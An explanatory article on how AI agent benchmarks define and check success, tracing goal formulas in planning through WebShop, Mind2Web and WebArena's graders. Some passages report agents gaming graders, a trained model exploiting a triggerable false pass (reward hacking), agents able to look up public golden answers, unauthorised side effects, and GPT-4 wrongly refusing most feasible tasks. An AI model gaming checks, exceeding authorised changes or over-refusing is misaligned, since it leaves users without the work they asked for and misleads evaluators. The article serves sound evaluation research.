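# Success criteria for AI agent tasks: machine-readable goals and golden outcomes in GAIA, WebArena and later benchmarks

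## What a checkable success criterion is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to act in an environment, such as a website, a database or a set of apps. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, to compare agents. Every task needs a success criterion, which is a rule for deciding which results count as completing the task. A benchmark run can involve thousands of attempts, so a computer has to be able to apply the rule without human supervision. WebArena and GAIA, two widely used benchmarks from 2023, rely on such rules.

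Older tests of language models, such as multiple-choice exams, were easy to grade because the model's answer could be compared with an answer key. An agent's work is harder to grade because it may produce an altered database, a paragraph of text or a record of eighty clicks. Someone has to decide in advance which of the many possible outcomes count as success, and write that decision down as code, a stored answer or instructions to another model.

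### The parts of a task

A task has four parts. The instruction is the request, in ordinary language. The environment is what the agent acts on, together with the tools it may use and whatever determines the effect of each action. The starting state is the environment's condition before the agent acts. The grader is the program, model or person that applies the success criterion and returns pass or fail. It may judge the end state (the environment's condition when the agent stops), the agent's final answer, the trajectory (the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations) or a combination of these.

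Task formats in use are close to this. In Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, a task is a folder with an instruction, an environment definition that includes the starting state, and a test script that must write a numeric reward to a fixed location. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and its format specifies more of the task explicitly. Each task has an instruction, an initial state, a set of tools, a list of changes the user has authorised and a list of goal conditions. The grader replays the agent's successful changes in order on the initial state, and counts the goal as met only if every condition holds in the resulting state.

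A checkable criterion is needed because an agent's own report of whether it finished may be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is what the database contains at the end. The guide also advises against grading an exact sequence of steps, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee.

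### What the user accepts and what the grader accepts

An agent might be asked to "order two litres of whole milk for delivery to my home tomorrow morning." The environment is a working copy of a supermarket's website. In the starting state, there are no orders, the basket is empty, and the account has two saved addresses, the user's home and an old flat. When the agent stops, a script reads the table of orders.

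A crude first version of the script might compare the agent's result with a single golden outcome, the reference result that a benchmark stores with a task. In this example, the golden outcome is one order line for product 4471, the shop's own two-litre bottle.

The results that the script accepts can differ from those the user would accept in only two ways. A false fail is an attempt that the grader rejects although the agent did the task. For example, the script rejects two one-litre bottles, which the user would be happy with. A false pass is an attempt that the grader accepts although the agent did not do the task, as when the script accepts product 4471 on its way to the user's old flat.

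Fixing one kind of error easily produces the other. Suppose the author drops the product number and searches the order for the word "milk". The check now accepts one-litre bottles, but it also accepts milk chocolate. A better script adds up the volume of whole milk in the order and requires two litres, the home address, a delivery slot tomorrow before noon, and exactly one order in the table. This handles most cases, but it's unclear from the instruction whether the user would accept four half-litre bottles at twice the price, or lactose-free whole milk. Only the user knows, so the benchmark's author has to guess. Anthropic offers a practical test for whether the guess is safe. Two experts in the domain should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and the task description should make clear everything that the grader checks.

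Real graders go wrong in these ways. Anthropic describes one that expected 96.124991… and penalised 96.12. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites an audit of widely used programs for checking mathematical answers. Four configurations of these programs accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The survey also gives an example of a false pass, in which a language model acting as grader approved a response consisting only of a colon.

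### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks and supplied the standard names for the two conditions that must hold for a score to be meaningful. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent did the task. In the milk example, this means the user's set and the script's set are the same. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

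A benchmark can have either property without the other. If the script is perfect but the checkout page of the copied shop refuses every payment card, no agent can order milk, and a score of zero reflects the broken page. If the milk order from an earlier attempt is still in the database, the script correctly finds one order that meets every condition, and an agent that does nothing passes. A better script would fix neither problem. The benchmark's author has to repair the environment in the first case and reset the starting state in the second.

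An infeasible task is one that no agent can complete, such as buying milk from a shop that has run out. Benchmark authors include such tasks to see whether the agent says they can't be done. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) treats feasibility as fixed by the task and its environment, so a feasible task stays feasible even if an agent fails it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) produces infeasible tasks in quantity by running several agents on ordinary tasks, finding the tools that every successful attempt used, and removing those tools.

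A side effect is a change to the environment that is not part of the task, such as starting a weekly milk subscription when the task is only to order milk once. A grader that checks only whether the milk was ordered will miss it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal also made at least one unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before the agent asks a clarifying question as a violation. Without those requests, the figure is 4.1 percent.

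When code cannot check whether a result is good, benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the result. Its instructions are often a rubric, a list of requirements that the judge checks separately when a result has no single golden outcome.

### What grader errors do to a score

Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent really does the task. Let n be the false-fail rate among real successes and f the false-pass rate among real failures. Passes come from two places. Real successes make up a share p of all attempts, and the grader lets through 1 − n of them. Real failures make up 1 − p, and the grader wrongly lets through f of them. So

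measured = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

A grader that rejects 10 percent of good work and accepts 5 percent of bad work can still produce a nearly correct success rate, because its errors can cancel. If an agent's true rate is 0.40, then 1,000 attempts include 400 real successes, of which 360 pass, and 600 real failures, of which 30 pass. The measured rate is 0.39, although the grader wrongly rejected 40 attempts and wrongly accepted 30. For an agent with a true rate of 0.80, the same grader gives a measured rate of 0.73.

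| True rate p | Real successes that pass | False passes | Measured score | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.030 | 0.390 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.010 | 0.730 | 1% |

False passes and false failures cancel exactly when the agent's true success rate is p = f/(n + f), where f is the grader's false-pass rate and n its false-failure rate. For this grader, that is one third. The score is too high below that point and too low above it, so the same grader overstates the success of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern for LLM judges. A perfect agent would score 0.90 here, and a reader could easily mistake the missing 0.10 for hard, unsolved tasks.

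It is possible to run the formula backwards. Solving for p gives

p = (measured − f)/(1 − n − f)

and putting in 0.73 duly returns 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The catch is that somebody has to find out n and f, by having people grade a sample of the same attempts. Lee and colleagues work out the price for a judge with n = 0.10 and f = 0.30 that reports a raw score of 0.30. Pinning down the true rate to an interval narrower than 0.1 takes roughly 200 human-graded examples, even if the benchmark itself is unlimited in size.

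If n and f are the same for every agent and sum to less than 1, grader errors don't change the ranking, sampling noise aside. They only shrink the gaps by a factor of 1 − n − f, so the true 40-point gap between 0.40 and 0.80 appears as 34 points. But n and f may well differ between agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.45 might phrase answers or finish tasks in ways the grader tends to reject, raising its n to 0.30. It would then score 0.34 and rank below the agent with a true rate of 0.40.

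### Rankings and rewards

A very similar problem occurred on a public leaderboard for an airline customer-service benchmark. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined the results of two scaffolds (programs that turn a language model into an agent), one general-purpose and one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold trailed by 13 points across nine models. But the grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose scaffold often ended its conversations differently. Only 51 percent of its attempts were graded, compared with 98 percent for the other scaffold, and the leaderboard recorded ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to those attempts, the general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied.

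Most of that rise comes from tasks that require no change to the database, which the rule passes whenever the agent leaves the data alone, so not all of it is evidence of skill. On tasks that do require a change, the rise was from 0.28 to 0.33. Still, the grader was the reason general-purpose agents appeared on the leaderboard to do much worse at specialised work.

Developers also use the same kinds of grader to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and the training program makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used WebArena's built-in graders for both training and testing. The graders gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which served as the reward on 647 training tasks and as the score on another 165 test tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from 8.5 to 44.8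 percent on the test tasks after imitating recorded demonstrations and then training on this reward. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how grading is built into the training software, which runs a task's own test script and uses the resulting number as the reward.

Checkable criteria also bring grader errors. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that WebArena's original grader misjudged certain tasks during training, and that the researchers left those attempts unchanged to keep the comparison between methods fair. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work on building and using training environments. They heard repeatedly that the most important quality in a task is resistance to agents that game the grader.

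An error does more harm in training if the agent can learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning down, and these errors again weaken the training signal by a factor of 1 − n − f. A false pass that the agent can trigger at will is far worse. In an experiment that the survey reviews, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with a grader deliberately designed to reward wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a clean grader. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop in accuracy, because the model gained too little from it to learn to use it.

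## Before 2023: goal conditions in planning and comparison with recorded actions

Long before language models could use a browser, researchers had two ways to define success for a program that acts. One, from the branch of AI called automated planning, which works out sequences of actions, is to write the goal as a logical formula that is either true or false in any given state of the world. The other is to record a person doing the task and compare the program's actions with the recording.

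### Goals as formulas

The planning approach goes back to *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as AT(B, b) for "box B is at location b". The task of getting boxes B and C to location a becomes the formula AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and". Each action has a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. For instance, pushing a box from m to n requires the robot and the box to be at m. The action deletes the statements that they are at m and adds statements that they are at n.

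STRIPS solves a problem when it reaches a set of statements from which a theorem prover can derive the goal, whatever actions led there. If two boxes start at location a and that already satisfies the goal, the problem is solved before the robot moves.

In 1998 a committee of planning researchers wrote a common language for a competition so that they could compare their programs on shared problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defines a solution as a series of actions that is possible from the initial situation and makes the goal true in the resulting situation. A goal can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not", and can require a condition to hold for all objects or for at least one. By default, any fact not listed as true at the start counts as false, so the starting state is completely specified.

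A goal for a parcel delivery might look like this in PDDL:

```
(:goal (and (at parcel1 office)
            (at van1 depot)))
```

The parcel has to be at the office and the van back at the depot. Suppose the planning problem also includes a gate, which can be broken or intact. Here are two possible end states:

| Fact | End state A | End state B |
|---|---|---|
| (at parcel1 office) | true | true |
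| (at van1 depot) | false | true |
| (broken gate1) | false | true |
| **Goal** | **false** | **true** |

In state A, the van is still outside the office, so the plan correctly fails. In state B, the van has driven through the gate on its way home, and the plan passes because the formula does not include the gate.

The author can add (not (broken gate1)), which protects this one gate. A broader condition, (forall (?x - physob) (not (broken ?x))), requires that no physical object is broken. But if a lamp was already broken before the van set out, and the van cannot mend it, no plan can satisfy this condition. Neither condition covers damage that the problem cannot express, such as a scratch on the van.

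Ghallab and colleagues' introductory example shows the same problem. A briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the user wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office but the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything in it, so the goal has to include the paycheck's location as a third condition. Without that condition, a planner could put the dictionary in the briefcase, carry the briefcase to the office with the paycheck still inside, and satisfy the goal.

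### Protecting what the goal leaves out

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper proposes two kinds of constraint that can be added to any goal. Under *dont-disturb*, a condition that was true at the start must stay true after every action. Under *restore*, the agent may make such a condition false along the way but must make it true again by the end.

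Both constraints are relative to the world's starting state, so the agent must not break anything else, but it doesn't have to repair what was already broken, such as the lamp. Weld and Etzioni ranked *dont-disturb* above the user's goal, so an agent that can free disk space only by destroying files that have no backups has to refuse. They ranked *restore* below the goal, since a user who asks for something untidy presumably wants it.

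PDDL included a version of this idea in 1998, called safety constraints, and its manual again used the example of files without a backup. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a history of the language from the main planning conference, the 2000 competition used a smaller version of PDDL that left out safety constraints and other features the first competition had not used. Later versions built on the smaller one.

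Conditions of this kind returned in 2005 with PDDL3. In Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, a goal applies to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Some of the new operators are:

- **always**: the condition holds in every state, including the first
- **sometime**: it holds in at least one state
- **within** t: it holds in some state no later than time t
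- **at-most-once**: it holds during at most one unbroken stretch

With these, an author can require that the gate is *always* intact, which rules out a plan that breaks the gate and repairs it before the end. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, a user wants to have a reservation whenever they are at a restaurant. Checking the end state could not establish this, because the user may have left the restaurant by then.

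PDDL3 also added preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. The problem's author gives each preference a weight, and the best plan has the lowest total penalty. In Gerevini and Long's example, a user has three jobs to finish. The penalty is 5 points for each hour, 4 for missing the sociable coffee break, 2 for taking no break at all, and 1 for leaving a paper unreviewed.

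| Plan (all three jobs finished) | Penalty at 5 points an hour | Penalty at 1 point an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, no break, no review | 27 | 11 |
| 6 hours, break alone, review | 34 | 10 |
| 8 hours, sociable break, review | 40 | 8 |

The middle column uses their weights, and the shortest plan scores highest. Reducing the penalty for an hour to 1 point reverses the ranking of the same plans. Anyone who combines several requirements into one score has to choose such weights, and the choice can determine which agent ranks first.

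### Rewards from a program

A planning goal is easy to check because the planner has a complete list of facts. Weld and Etzioni state the usual assumptions: the agent fully knows the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. A website provides no such list, so checking a result there requires writing code to extract the relevant facts, which is much easier for someone who also built the site.

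Early web environments used that approach. MiniWoB, part of the 2017 World of Bits benchmark, consists of small artificial web pages, and a program computes the reward for each attempt. These pages were far simpler than real ones. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task for MiniWoB++, an extended version, compared with an average of 1,135 elements per page for the real web pages in its own dataset.

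WebShop was a larger attempt. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. They showed workers a product and had them write an instruction for buying it, which produced 12,087 instructions. An agent reads the instruction, searches the shop, picks a product and options such as size or colour, and clicks "Buy". It then receives a reward between 0 and 1:

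r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price condition) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The price condition is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise. The attributes are short labels, such as "waterproof", that the agent cannot see. The factor r_type is low when the agent buys an obviously different type of product. Without it, an agent asked for butter could earn a high reward by buying plant-based meat, since both may be cruelty-free, non-GMO and available in packs of two.

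One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The corresponding goal has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Assuming r_type is 1, an agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair for 60 dollars but in white scores 3/4. It also scores 3/4 if the pair meets every requirement except waterproofing. The formula weights all requirements equally, regardless of which matters most to the buyer.

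Any product that meets all the requirements can earn the full reward, even if it isn't the one the worker saw. WebShop therefore avoids the problem in the earlier example, where two one-litre bottles of milk failed because they didn't match the single golden outcome. But the reward still depends on product labels. Yao and colleagues extracted common two-word phrases from the product texts, checked them by hand and kept 670 as attributes. If a seller described a suitable shoe in unusual words, it could well lack the label, and the agent would lose credit for a good purchase.

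Yao and colleagues report the average reward, multiplied by 100, and the success rate, which counts only attempts with a reward of exactly 1.

| Shopper | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Model trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The simple rule is to paste the instruction into the search box and buy the first result without choosing any options. This earns nearly half the available score but succeeds on fewer than one in ten tasks. Reinforcement learning on the partial reward raised the average score but not the success rate. The model got better at matching attributes, product type and price, but worse at choosing options. Yao and colleagues describe it as greedier because it looked at fewer products before buying. Partial credit gives a weak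 agent something to learn from, but here it also rewarded purchases a customer would return.

Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt, so the grader has only one purchase to check. The agent does not enter a delivery address and cannot place a second order by accident. When Yao and colleagues tried their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, they had to score the results for the 100 test instructions by hand.

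### Matching a recorded demonstration

Mind2Web, from June 2023, gave up site-specific graders in order to use real websites. It covered 137 sites, too many to rebuild with a grader for each. Paid workers proposed tasks, carried them out on the live sites and recorded every step. After checking the recordings, Deng and colleagues kept 2,350 tasks, averaging 7.3 actions each.

For each step, the benchmark stores a snapshot of the page and a reference action. The action pairs an element on the page, such as a button or text box, with an operation: click, type or select an option. The agent receives the task, the snapshot and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation are correct, including any text to type. The task succeeds only if every step succeeds.

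The agent never actually carries out its actions. At each step, the earlier actions that it sees are those of the human worker, even where it predicted something else. Suppose the task is to find a two-bedroom flat in Leeds for under £1,000 a month, and the agent likes to set the price first:

| Step | Recorded action | Agent's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "Leeds" in the search box | Type "Leeds" in the search box | pass |
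| 2 | Click "Search" | Click "Search" | pass |
| 3 | Select two bedrooms | Select £1,000 maximum | fail |
| 4 | Select £1,000 maximum | Select £1,000 maximum | pass |

On the live site, setting the price and then the number of bedrooms would lead to the same list of flats, but here the agent gets credit for three of the four steps and fails the task.

Small differences of this kind add up over a task. If an agent never makes a mistake but has an independent 10 percent chance at each step of choosing a good action that differs from the recording, it passes a seven-step task with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Deng and colleagues' strongest model by step success matched 52.0 percent of steps in the easiest test setting and completed 5.2 percent of tasks. They attributed the low task rate to at least one wrong step in most tasks, but the scores alone don't distinguish wrong steps from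 harmless differences.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reject valid alternative routes. They treated equivalent elements on the same page as interchangeable, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which introduces a web agent trained on recorded workflows, describes two such cases. The agent sometimes selected an element nested inside the reference element, and the benchmark marked it wrong even though both elements did exactly the same thing. The agent also clicked on a text box before typing, as most people do, where the recording had only the typing.

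False passes should be much rarer, since an agent that reproduces every step of a correct demonstration would normally get the correct result. In the earlier formula, n is large and f is close to zero, so the task score is likely to be too low. The step score can be too high, because the benchmark puts the agent back on the right path after every mistake, whereas on a live site one wrong click can make all the later steps fail.

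### The gap in mid-2023

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that a grader should check whether the agent achieved the goal, since any sufficiently complex task has several valid routes. This applies the planning view of success to websites. They compared seven earlier benchmarks on properties including whether the environment was realistic and whether the grader checked functional correctness, meaning the result of the agent's actions.

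None of the seven benchmarks both had a realistic environment and checked results. MiniWoB++, WebShop and ALFRED, a simulator for household tasks, checked results in simplified environments. Mind2Web and two others had realistic environments but did not check results, and VirtualHome did neither. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison to introduce their own benchmark, WebArena, and whether WebShop counts as realistic is a matter of judgement, since its shop was full of real Amazon products. But WebShop and Mind2Web support their point. To grade purchases automatically, Yao and colleagues had to build their own shop for WebShop. Deng and colleagues used real sites for Mind2Web, but had to give up checking results to do so. WebArena combined realism with checking by running working copies of full-scale websites and using programs to inspect what the agent had done.

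## 2023: WebArena and programs that inspect the site

WebArena is a set of working websites that researchers run on their own machines. To decide what to build, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and sorted them by purpose. Four kinds of site stood out, and WebArena has one of each: a shop, a forum, a site for collaborative software development, and a site for managing an online store. It also has a map and reference works.

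| Site | Built with | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 95 boards with 127,390 posts |
| Software development | GitLab | 300 code repositories |
| Store management | Magento's administration pages | Magento's own sample store |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | the north-eastern United States |
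| Reference works | Kiwix, an offline reader | English Wikipedia and user manuals |

The agent starts logged in as a particular user. On the shopping site it is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, and in the back office it is the store's owner, with permission to change everything. A phrase such as "my latest order" therefore refers to a specific order.

### Why a fixed copy can be checked

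One WebArena task is to find when the user last bought shampoo. WebArena's shop has one customer with one purchase history, so a person can look up the answer once and store it as the golden outcome. On a live shop, the answer would differ between customers and change with the next shampoo purchase.

For tasks that change something, the main advantage of running the site is being able to query its database, since an outsider sees only what the pages display. The agent can also delete reviews and place orders, which no live shop would let a research project do hundreds of times a day. Live sites also block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, and they change their content and settings without notice, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks.

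This brings back most of what the planning researchers assumed about their worlds. The starting state is known, nobody else interferes, and each action has a predictable effect. Zhou and colleagues define the environment by its states S, actions A, observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives exactly one next state for each state and action. Their reward function takes the whole sequence of actions and states as input, so a criterion could in principle refer to any moment of an attempt, as in PDDL3, although the examples in their paper use only the agent's answer or the final state.

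Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing the site's code and data. To reset a site, the researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes a few seconds to a minute.

The usual procedure makes little use of this. In their public code repository, Zhou and colleagues tell users to reset the sites after running all 812 tasks. Each task's file has a field for requesting a reset, but it is set to "false" in every task, according to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1*, the documentation of a revised version of the benchmark. An agent's changes to the sites therefore last for the rest of the run. One task tells the agent to delete a scammer's reviews in the back office, and another asks how many of the store's reviews contain the word "disappointed". If an agent deletes the wrong reviews in the first task, its count in the second may be correct but no longer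 match the stored answer.

### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. Each task had to take more than one or two actions, and they tried to avoid obvious ideas such as creating an account. They wrote each task as a template with blanks. "Create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" becomes several tasks when different site names fill the blanks. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, an average of between three and four each.

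The tasks fall into three groups. In information-seeking tasks, the agent must give an answer in words. In navigation tasks, it must reach a certain page. In the rest, it must create or change something, such as a post, an order or a privacy setting.

Templates save work, but the tasks from one template share its defects, so vague wording in a template makes three or four tasks vague. Difficulty can still vary within a template. "Fork metaseq" requires making a personal copy of one repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires copying many. GPT-4 solved every task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues analysed.

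### Checking an answer

For information-seeking tasks, the grader compares the agent's answer with the stored one in one of three ways:

- **exact_match** passes an answer only if it is identical to the stored text.
- **must_include** passes any answer that contains the stored text.
- **fuzzy_match** asks a language model whether the two mean the same.

In one of the paper's examples, the task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the check is exact_match with "Samantha Jones". By the paper's definition, the agent must reply with just the name, so "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails.

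Another task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. The grader applies must_include to "Sean Miller" and to "sean@gmail.com", and both checks must succeed. The agent can word its reply freely, and a reply with only the name fails, as it should. But must_include doesn't check the rest of the reply, so an agent that gives the right name and email address along with three wrong email addresses also passes.

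In the third task, the agent must compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. The stored answers are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". Searching the reply for the two times would accept an answer that swapped them and reject one that gave the walking time as "2 hours 58 minutes". The grader therefore uses fuzzy_match for both.

The LLM judge behind fuzzy_match was a 2023 version of GPT-4. In its prompt, the judge is an assistant helping a teacher grade a student, and it must end with "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct". Only "correct" earns the point.

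Zhou and colleagues compared 40 of this judge's verdicts with their own and agreed with 39. They also tested it on dates and durations, which are the answers to 49 of the 82 tasks that need the judge. In those tasks, the judge only has to recognise the same value in another format. They generated 900 test cases for dates and 900 for durations, and GPT-4 got all of them right.

That is good evidence for those 49 tasks. Answers to the other 33 can differ in more than format, and the evidence for them is the sample of 40. One error in that sample is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 13 percent. The judge can also change without anyone editing a task. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, documentation for a later benchmark that reuses WebArena's grading code, lists GPT-4o as the judge.

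### Checking an action

When the task is to reach a page or change something, a small program called a locator fetches the information needed for grading from the site. Depending on what is practical, the locator queries the site's database, calls the site's API (its interface for other programs) or runs a line of JavaScript that selects one element of a web page. The grader then compares the fetched text with required values, using exact_match or must_include.

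In the fourth example, the user wants to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them. The locator reads the address of the page where the agent stopped. That address must be identical to GitLab's address for merge requests assigned to "byteblaze", the user's account name.

The address shows where the agent ended up, but not whether it registered that the task was complete. ServiceNow's documentation describes two resulting kinds of false pass. An agent can run out of steps while it happens to be on the right page, or it can mistake the task for a request for information, fail to find that information, and still pass because it was looking in the right place.

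The last example is a request to post a question, "whether I need a car in NYC". In plain words, the grader does this:

```
url  = the address of the agent's latest post
body = the text of that post
pass if url contains "/f/nyc"
    and body contains "a car in NYC"
```

The grader gets the address from the last state of the attempt, opens that page and extracts the post's text. The first condition requires the post to be on the forum's New York board, and the second requires it to have the right content. Any route to such a post is acceptable, which solves the problem Mind2Web had with alternative clicks.

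The author of this check left out "whether I need", presumably so that an agent can write a natural question such as "Do I need a car in NYC?" The remaining four words still allow errors in both directions. Here are two constructed examples, both posted on the New York board:

| Constructed post | Contains "a car in NYC"? | Grader | Task done? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm selling a car in NYC. Message me for photos." | yes | pass | no | false pass |
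| "I'm moving to New York City in May. Do I need a car?" | no | fail | yes | false fail |

As with the milk order, making the phrase longer or shorter would only replace one kind of error with the other, because the program only searches for a string, while the user cares about what is being asked in the post.

The program also checks only the latest post. An agent could post the same question on ten other boards first and still pass, as long as the New York post came last. As with the broken gate in the planning example, the database records the ten unwanted posts, but the criterion doesn't refer to them.

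Some tasks need several kinds of check. According to OpenJarvis' documentation of the original code, the grader scores the answer, the page address and the page content separately and multiplies the results, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. An order that met three out of four requirements would get no credit in WebArena, whereas WebShop would have given it partial credit.

### A task's configuration file

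Zhou and colleagues' repository stores each task in a structured text file. This is the first one, without the template's number and the fields for annotators' notes:

```
{
  "task_id": 0,
  "sites": ["shopping_admin"],
  "require_login": true,
  "storage_state": "./.auth/shopping_admin_state.json",
  "start_url": "__SHOPPING_ADMIN__",
  "geolocation": null,
  "intent_template": "What is the top-{{n}} best-selling product in {{year}}",
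  "instantiation_dict": {"n": 1, "year": 2022},
  "intent": "What is the top-1 best-selling product in 2022",
  "require_reset": false,
  "eval": {
    "eval_types": ["string_match"],
    "reference_answers": {"exact_match": "Quest Lumaflex™ Band"},
    "reference_url": "",
    "program_html": []
  }
}
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| task_id, sites | number the task and list the sites it needs |
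| require_login, storage_state | start the agent logged in, using a saved cookie |
| start_url | sets the first page; a script replaces the placeholder with the local address |
| geolocation | could set the browser's location, but is empty in every task |
| intent_template, instantiation_dict | hold the template and the values for its blanks |
| intent | holds the finished instruction for the agent |
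| require_reset | could request a fresh copy of the site |
| eval_types | lists the checks to run: string_match for an answer, url_match for a page address, program_html for content on a page |
| reference_answers | holds the golden answer and the way to compare it |
| reference_url | holds the required page address, if there is one |
| program_html | lists page checks, each with a page to open, a locator and the required contents |

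The success criterion is everything under "eval". It's short, and in this case a person can easily see what it will reject. Since the comparison is exact_match, an agent that leaves out the trademark sign fails by the paper's definition. The file, including the golden answer, is public, so a model may have seen it in training, and an agent with open web access could look it up.

A mistake in one field can invalidate a task. The README of a modified version of WebArena, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, lists several such mistakes. In task 584, the agent must create a forum board called Karaoke with certain words in its sidebar, but the check opens the board's front page instead of its edit page. In task 644, the agent must post in the "games" board, but the forum has only "gaming".

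### Tasks labelled "N/A"

Task 644 is strictly speaking impossible, but only by accident. Zhou and colleagues also included infeasible tasks on purpose, modeled on reading tests with unanswerable questions. Some ask for information that the site doesn't have, such as the shop's phone number. Others require a permission the user doesn't have or a function the site doesn't offer. The stored answer is "N/A", and the agent has to reply with something equivalent.

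The label is harder to verify than an ordinary golden answer. One successful route proves that a task is feasible, but an annotator who marks a task infeasible has to rule out every route, including finding a phone number in a product description.

Agents also need to know that giving up is allowed. Zhou and colleagues' prompt included a hint telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. With the hint, GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9 percent of the feasible tasks impossible. They then ran the agents again without it. Their published percentages fit a benchmark with 36 infeasible and 776 feasible tasks, which makes it possible to work back to the number of passes:

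| Agent, reasoning step by step | Feasible tasks passed (of 776) | Infeasible tasks passed (of 36) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with hint | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 without hint | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 with hint | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 without hint | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

With the tasks and grader unchanged, removing the one-sentence hint from the prompt raised GPT-4's overall score and lowered GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 passed 34 more feasible tasks and 12 fewer infeasible ones. It still passed 16 infeasible tasks by explaining why it could not do them, which GPT-3.5 rarely did.

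The 54.9 percent corresponds to about 426 feasible tasks that GPT-4 wrongly called impossible. It correctly refused 28 tasks, so only about 6 percent of its refusals were right. Those 28 refusals still made up nearly a third of its score with the hint.

An agent that replied "N/A" to every task without opening a page would pass all 36 infeasible ones and score 4.4 percent. The weakest model that Zhou and colleagues tested, Google's text-bison-001, scored 5.05 percent. The "N/A" passes satisfy the grader's rule, but they don't test whether an agent can find out that something is impossible, as the tasks were meant to do. This is a failure of task validity, which Zhou and colleagues at least made visible by reporting feasible and infeasible tasks separately.

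### Annotators and the human baseline

Zhou and colleagues and one outside annotator wrote the golden answers. Two people answered each question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Three of the researchers who knew JavaScript wrote the programs for the remaining tasks. To do so, they had to carry out each task in full and inspect the intermediate states, and the group often discussed difficult cases together. In October 2023, a few months after the release, the group rechecked the whole dataset and corrected the annotation errors they found.

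To measure human performance, Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five computer science students. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24 percent), taking 110 seconds on average. They did somewhat worse on questions (74.68 percent) than on the other tasks (81.32 percent). All five were familiar with software. Many WebArena tasks require this familiarity, since an ordinary user may not know what a merge request is.

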